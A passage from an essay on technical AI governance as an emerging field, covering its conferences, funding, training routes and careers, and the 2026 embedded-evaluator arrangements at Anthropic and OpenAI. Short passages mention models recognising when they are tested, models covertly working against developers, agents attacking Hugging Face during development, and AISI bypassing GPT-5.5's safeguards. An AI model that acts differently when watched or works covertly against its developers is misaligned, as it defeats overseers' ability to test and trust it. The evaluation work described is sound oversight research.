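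The drawback is that authors who want a lasting, formally reviewed publication have to go to another field. Reuel and colleagues published their problem list in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Soder, Reuel, Bucknall and Undheim published their earlier position paper at ICML's main conference. Work on audits and accountability often goes to AI ethics conferences instead. Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh, for example, presented a governance paper in Copenhagen, then published a different one with Holli Sargeant in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. That paper, *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), examines how to govern technologies that people control with ordinary language.

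The ethics conferences are small by comparison. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The seven conferences on machine learning and language processing accepted 97.5 per cent of them, and the three on ethics and society accepted the rest. These figures cover every subject, so they do not show where governance papers are published, only which conferences' reviewers control most of the publication space.

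The Hong Kong organisers planned a peer-reviewed volume in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. Contributors whose two-page abstracts were accepted could submit full papers for it by the end of December 2026. AIGOV also offered proceedings, which contributors could opt out of. These two meetings, among those with the weakest links to the 2024 problem list, offered formal publication, but the workshop run by the list's founders did not.

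### Who decides what is good

Much of the work never goes through a conference. Aarne, Fist and Withers published their study of chip security through the think tank CNAS, and MIRI publishes its own research. A think tank can ask experts to comment on a report, but it chooses them and decides whether to publish. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence, so the prize for Cankaya is useful as an outside judgement.

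Funders influence the work before there are results to review. After the AViD workshop, its organisers offered quick research grants on its topics. They also advertised an incubator run by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and a call from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that would publish winning proposals and pay $10,000 for each. In a small field, the people who invite the speakers may also choose whose next project gets funded. They may choose well, but an author they overlook has few alternatives.

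The standards are unsettled too. AViD's agenda included the questions of how to evaluate verification mechanisms against an opponent who tries to evade them and what benchmarks this would require.

### Fast fields and slow journals

A machine learning researcher might find all this unremarkable. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, also relies on workshops, and few people would call it an exchange between older disciplines for that reason. Its 2025 workshop at NeurIPS attracted more than 600 people, according to ICML's programme. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) announced that the field's workshop in Seoul was non-archival.

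Missing formal review may not be much of a loss either. When NeurIPS was still called NIPS, Mikio Braun wrote that its reviews resembled a lottery and that workshops were where "all the relevant people of a field come together", but that workshop papers did not really count. Colin Raffel, another machine learning researcher, complained in *Throwback Thursday* (2026) that most reviews of a recent batch of papers were "cursory and incorrect". These are the opinions of two researchers, one of whom had just had papers rejected, but both know the review system that governance authors are supposedly missing out on.

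Preprints are also fast, which matters because a study of a new chip or model can be out of date before a journal accepts it. 404 Media describes arXiv as particularly important for fast-moving research such as machine learning. But arXiv has become less open to review articles and position papers, which governance researchers often write. Since late 2025, its moderators have required such papers in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference first, because AI tools had made them easy to mass-produce. A policy argument accepted only at a workshop may therefore be rejected. The effect should be limited, since The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers, including those on the social impact of technology, are exempt.

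*Reproducibility* (2025) warns that the number of AI publications is growing so quickly that policymakers may struggle to find reliable results, and that companies could exploit the confusion. An official deciding whether to require a chip mechanism usually cannot check a preprint by running the code, as a machine learning researcher often can, and so has a greater need for a reviewer who understands both the mechanism and the rule.

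The comparison with interpretability is a good defence of workshops and preprints but a weaker defence of the field's independence. Interpretability researchers study neural networks, so the reviewers at a machine learning conference come from their parent field and can judge a paper's central claim. A governance paper's central claim may be that a treaty would work, which those reviewers don't normally assess.

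For now, the evidence on venues fits an exchange better than a creole, because technical AI governance has a forum but not yet an institution. People from the field choose the papers at the ICML workshops and can reward work for its usefulness to governance. The same few names also recur in Vancouver, Seoul, Copenhagen and San Francisco, as one would expect of a community that is beginning to form. But machine learning researchers control whether the ICML workshop continues, and authors who need formal publication usually have to satisfy reviewers in machine learning, security or ethics.

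## Who does the work, and who trains, employs and pays them

A reviewer needs to understand both hardware and policy to judge a chip mechanism and the rule it serves. For practitioners, the test of a creole field is whether any of them learned both subjects together as their first research training.

In 2026 it is too early to tell from the number of doctorates whether technical AI governance is a young discipline or a passing exchange between fields. Reuel and colleagues first published their list of problems in July 2024. A student who read it that summer and began a doctorate in the autumn would finish in about 2028 in Britain, and probably later in the United States. Few people would therefore have doctorates in technical AI governance yet, even if it is a young discipline.

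Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, who led the paper "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", come closest to having trained in the field itself. Reuel was studying for a doctorate in computer science at Stanford when the paper appeared. Bucknall had been working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit, and moved to Oxford for doctoral research, where he had an email address at the engineering department's robotics group. Both were learning to do research while they defined the subject. But their degrees come from parent disciplines, whose examiners decide whether the research is good enough.

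Bo and colleagues' survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics gives a rough picture of the wider workforce. About 68 per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 71 per cent worked in universities. They had spent an average of 4.4 years in AI safety or ethics. Respondents chose a primary area from technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, so anyone in technical AI governance had to choose between "technical" and "governance".

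Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 people, seven of whom were students. None of the four governance researchers in the group was a student, and all four had at least six years of experience. This is weak evidence that governance draws on established people, because there were only four of them and the survey's recruiters mostly looked for people who had published or held senior positions.

### Short routes in

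People can enter the field in less time than a doctorate takes. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, teaches AI governance online through readings and group discussions, usually over a few weeks. GovAI offers fellowships of about three months, in which each fellow does a supervised research project. MATS, a mentoring programme in Berkeley, began with research on AI alignment and now also takes people who want to work on governance. Its main phase has lasted ten to twelve weeks. In the United States, the Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in government offices and think tanks for up to two years.

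A few weeks of discussion can teach someone to follow an argument about compute thresholds, but this is closer to a language class for visitors than to research training. The Horizon Fellowship transfers expertise that people acquired elsewhere. A three-month project could serve as research training for a fellow straight from an undergraduate degree, who may never have done research before. A fellow with a doctorate in cryptography can use the same project to bring referred expertise into a new job.

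This makes the usual measure of a programme's success hard to interpret. If a programme reports that most of its former participants work in AI safety, the total will include both someone who trains models at a company and someone who designs inspections for a treaty. The practitioners test requires a narrower count of how many people whose first research project was in technical AI governance still worked in the field five years later. Nobody who started after the list came out will reach that point before 2029.

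Employers have looked for people trained in other fields. In May 2024 METR advertised for machine learning engineers to help build its tests. Cankaya's list of the people needed for treaty verification also included enterprise salespeople, venture capitalists and anyone else who had "adjacent skills" and could learn fast.

### Where the jobs are

Several kinds of institution employ people in the field, including universities and think tanks. Reuel and colleagues' list of problems gives the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the University of Oxford, as an affiliation for both Bucknall and Robert Trager, a political scientist. Think tanks employ people to turn technical work into proposals. The same paper lists Tim Fist, the former engineer who helped write the 2024 report on chip security, under two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Center for a New American Security.

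MIRI's Technical Governance Team is one of the few teams with the subject in its name. Its staff can work on the subject full time without presenting it as machine learning or law. But the team's papers for the 2026 workshop all dealt with restraining AI development or checking that others were restraining it, in line with MIRI's aims. Someone who wanted to study how a court could verify unlearning would probably need a different employer.

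Governments hire for more immediate needs. AISI employs researchers to test models, and the European AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Soder argues in *The Need for Technical Research & Expertise in Support of AI Governance* that public bodies will need technical experts to write standards, since someone has to identify the risk and also judge whether a proposed safeguard is effective and feasible.

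Independent evaluators also do some of the work. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, also test other organisations' models. AI companies now employ people to deal with these evaluators. Lama Ahmad is OpenAI's "frontier assurances lead", a job like that of the ambassadors whom gravitational wave physicists sent to the astronomers.

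### Nine careers since 2024

If technical AI governance is a rotating exchange between disciplines, we would expect many of its people to have returned to the disciplines they came from. Someone who leaves a think tank for a university and keeps working on the same problems is still in the same profession, so that move is evidence that the field is distinct.

Nine people either led work on the 2024 list of problems or organised one of the two ICML workshops. Public documents show what six of them did next.

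| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anka Reuel | Stanford, 2024 | Stanford, 2025 |
| Robert Trager | Oxford, 2024 | Oxford, 2025 |
| Ben Bucknall | GovAI, 2024 | Oxford, 2025 |
| Lisa Soder | The European think tank interface, 2024 | Left interface; organised the 2026 workshop |
| Carlos Mougan | Co-organised the 2025 workshop | EU AI Office, December 2025 |
| Kevin Wei | Co-wrote a paper for the 2025 workshop | Organised the 2026 workshop |

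Reuel and Trager stayed where they were until at least 2025. Bucknall moved from a non-profit to a university, and Mougan was working for a government body. Soder and Wei were still active in the field in July 2026. None of the six appears to have returned to a parent discipline.

The programme of the workshop by Bucknall and colleagues lists no affiliations for the other three organisers, Fazl Barez, Michael Osborne and Siddharth Swaroop, and helping to organise one workshop does not mean they have made a career in the field. Osborne was a professor of machine learning at Oxford long before the field had a name, and he may have taken part without moving into it.

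Two more contributors to the list stayed with their employers. Jessica Newman was at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists her there. Irene Solaiman was at Hugging Face in 2024 and was its policy chief in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Even if these six people had been selected at random, finding no departures among them would be compatible with a true departure rate of up to 39 per cent, because 0.61⁶ is about 5 per cent. The sample is also far from random. People who lead a project or organise a workshop are more committed than the average contributor, and whoever organised the second workshop had by definition not left. The table would also miss a cryptographer who wrote one paper for the Vancouver workshop and then returned to cryptography.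 Dan Boneh, the Stanford cryptographer among the Vancouver authors, is an obvious candidate.

The sample makes it less likely that everyone in the exchange, including the organisers, is there temporarily. It is compatible with a small permanent core and a much larger number of visitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies created a new kind of job when they began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices. Until then, evaluators had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this was too late. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company before its release. Second, many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by questioning the model. Third, models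 can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

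Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It gave the six-member METR team company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, though it can require redactions.

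A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research would look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, would help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. This is fair, since an assessor whose work is mainly for the company is more like a consultant than an inspector.

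The terms vary. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest conditions.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
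| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Other conditions | Anthropic has no veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff members Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

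The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these conditions. Transluce's staff will see at least one such model, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The board committee will learn what Transluce finds, but the public and other evaluators will not.

A different restriction applies to what Apollo learns in conversations. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds the gap in the records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permissions of this last kind "meta-transparency" rights, because they let an evaluator describe the limits of an assessment when it cannot describe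 the evidence.

Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before there were standards.

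### What the access produced

METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic took slightly more than half a person-year of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff were embedded there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

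METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models in the main calculation, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Part of the difference could be because Anthropic understated its earlier models' scores, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

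The estimates are rough, but they gave outsiders a figure for something that only the company had been able to see. NPR reported that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to having AI build its own successors, and that some people called for new regulation.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. Anthropic said the redacted information could have helped other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

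### Who pays

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the assessment. OpenAI similarly pays for Transluce's computing, devices and workspace but not its staff, so both organizations have to fund salaries from other sources.

Much of METR's money comes from donors. In 2024 it received support through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, $71 million would pay for 142 researchers for a year. That is a lot for a non-profit, but AI companies deal in much larger sums. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times as much, and that Goodfire turned it down.

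Donors free evaluators from depending on the companies they assess, but donors' priorities also influence which problems people can make a career of. A philanthropist who worries mainly about humanity losing control of AI has good reason to fund tests for deception, but less reason to fund research on how a court could confirm that a company had removed stolen data from a model.

A government institute can offer stable jobs without asking companies or philanthropists for funds, but ministers set its purpose, and governments change their policies. President Trump, for example, revoked the order that had required American developers to evaluate their models.

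Some evaluators also sell products. Apollo's website advertises a monitoring tool called Watcher, and part of Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against the company. Apollo could have a conflict of interest if it ever assessed a Watcher customer or a company that had chosen a rival tool. But the revenue would make Apollo less dependent on donors, so a mix of income sources might still be healthier than relying on one.

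### Whether the evaluators are independent

Refusing a company's money does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Before Anthropic published its terms, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges's reasons were that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

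The most serious of these criticisms is about authority. A bank supervisor enters a bank under the law and can report to an agency with powers over it, whereas METR enters Anthropic with Anthropic's consent. The October terms partly answer the criticism, since Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's conclusions, and METR showed in November that it would publicise the extent of the redactions. But a company that dislikes an assessment can still decline to arrange another one.

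Government evaluators don't rely on AI companies for their salaries, but they still rely on them for access to models unless the law provides it. In April 2026, AISI bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI depended on the company for access and could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

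Social ties are harder to regulate because so few people can do the work. Anyone who understands how a leading company trains its models probably learned it at such a company or from people who work there. If regulators applied accountancy's rules on personal relationships now, they might disqualify many of the best evaluators. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include both expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company, but a small field cannot easily supply people with both. Training more people outside the companies would help with both independence and the practitioners test.

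OpenAI's protocol also covers disclosures of conflicts and "cool off periods". In older professions, such periods delay an inspector's move to a company they have inspected. The rule exists because people will want to make that move, and it would make little sense if assessors worked on only a single project. Transluce will report the conditions of its work using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is another sign that evaluators are starting to write their own professional rules.

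### A profession without a textbook

An embedded assessor needs skills that neither a machine learning researcher nor an auditor normally learns. They have to decide which access to ask for in a six-week visit, how far to rely on an engineer's remark, and whether a conclusion still stands after the company has removed the evidence for it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around a developer's specific safety claims, which the assessor would try to verify or falsify. Apollo adapted many of these principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

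Financial auditors check a company's accounts against existing accounting rules, but AI assessors lack comparable standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Assessors will have to develop their methods while using them, as the first radar engineers did.

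Technical AI governance does not yet pass the practitioners test. It has dedicated jobs, a core of people who have stayed for at least a year or two, and perhaps a handful whose first serious research was in the field, but it does not yet have a generation of newcomers taught by people who were themselves trained in it. Most of the known employers still recruit machine learning engineers, security specialists and policy researchers, and teach them the rest on the job.

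Secrecy may slow the next step. The Radiation Laboratory also worked in secret, but after the war it published its methods in a 28-volume series, so students who had never been there could learn them. Companies have set no date for releasing the evidence they show embedded assessors. A student who reads METR's assessment of Anthropic can learn which kinds of evidence mattered most, but not how METR weighed them.
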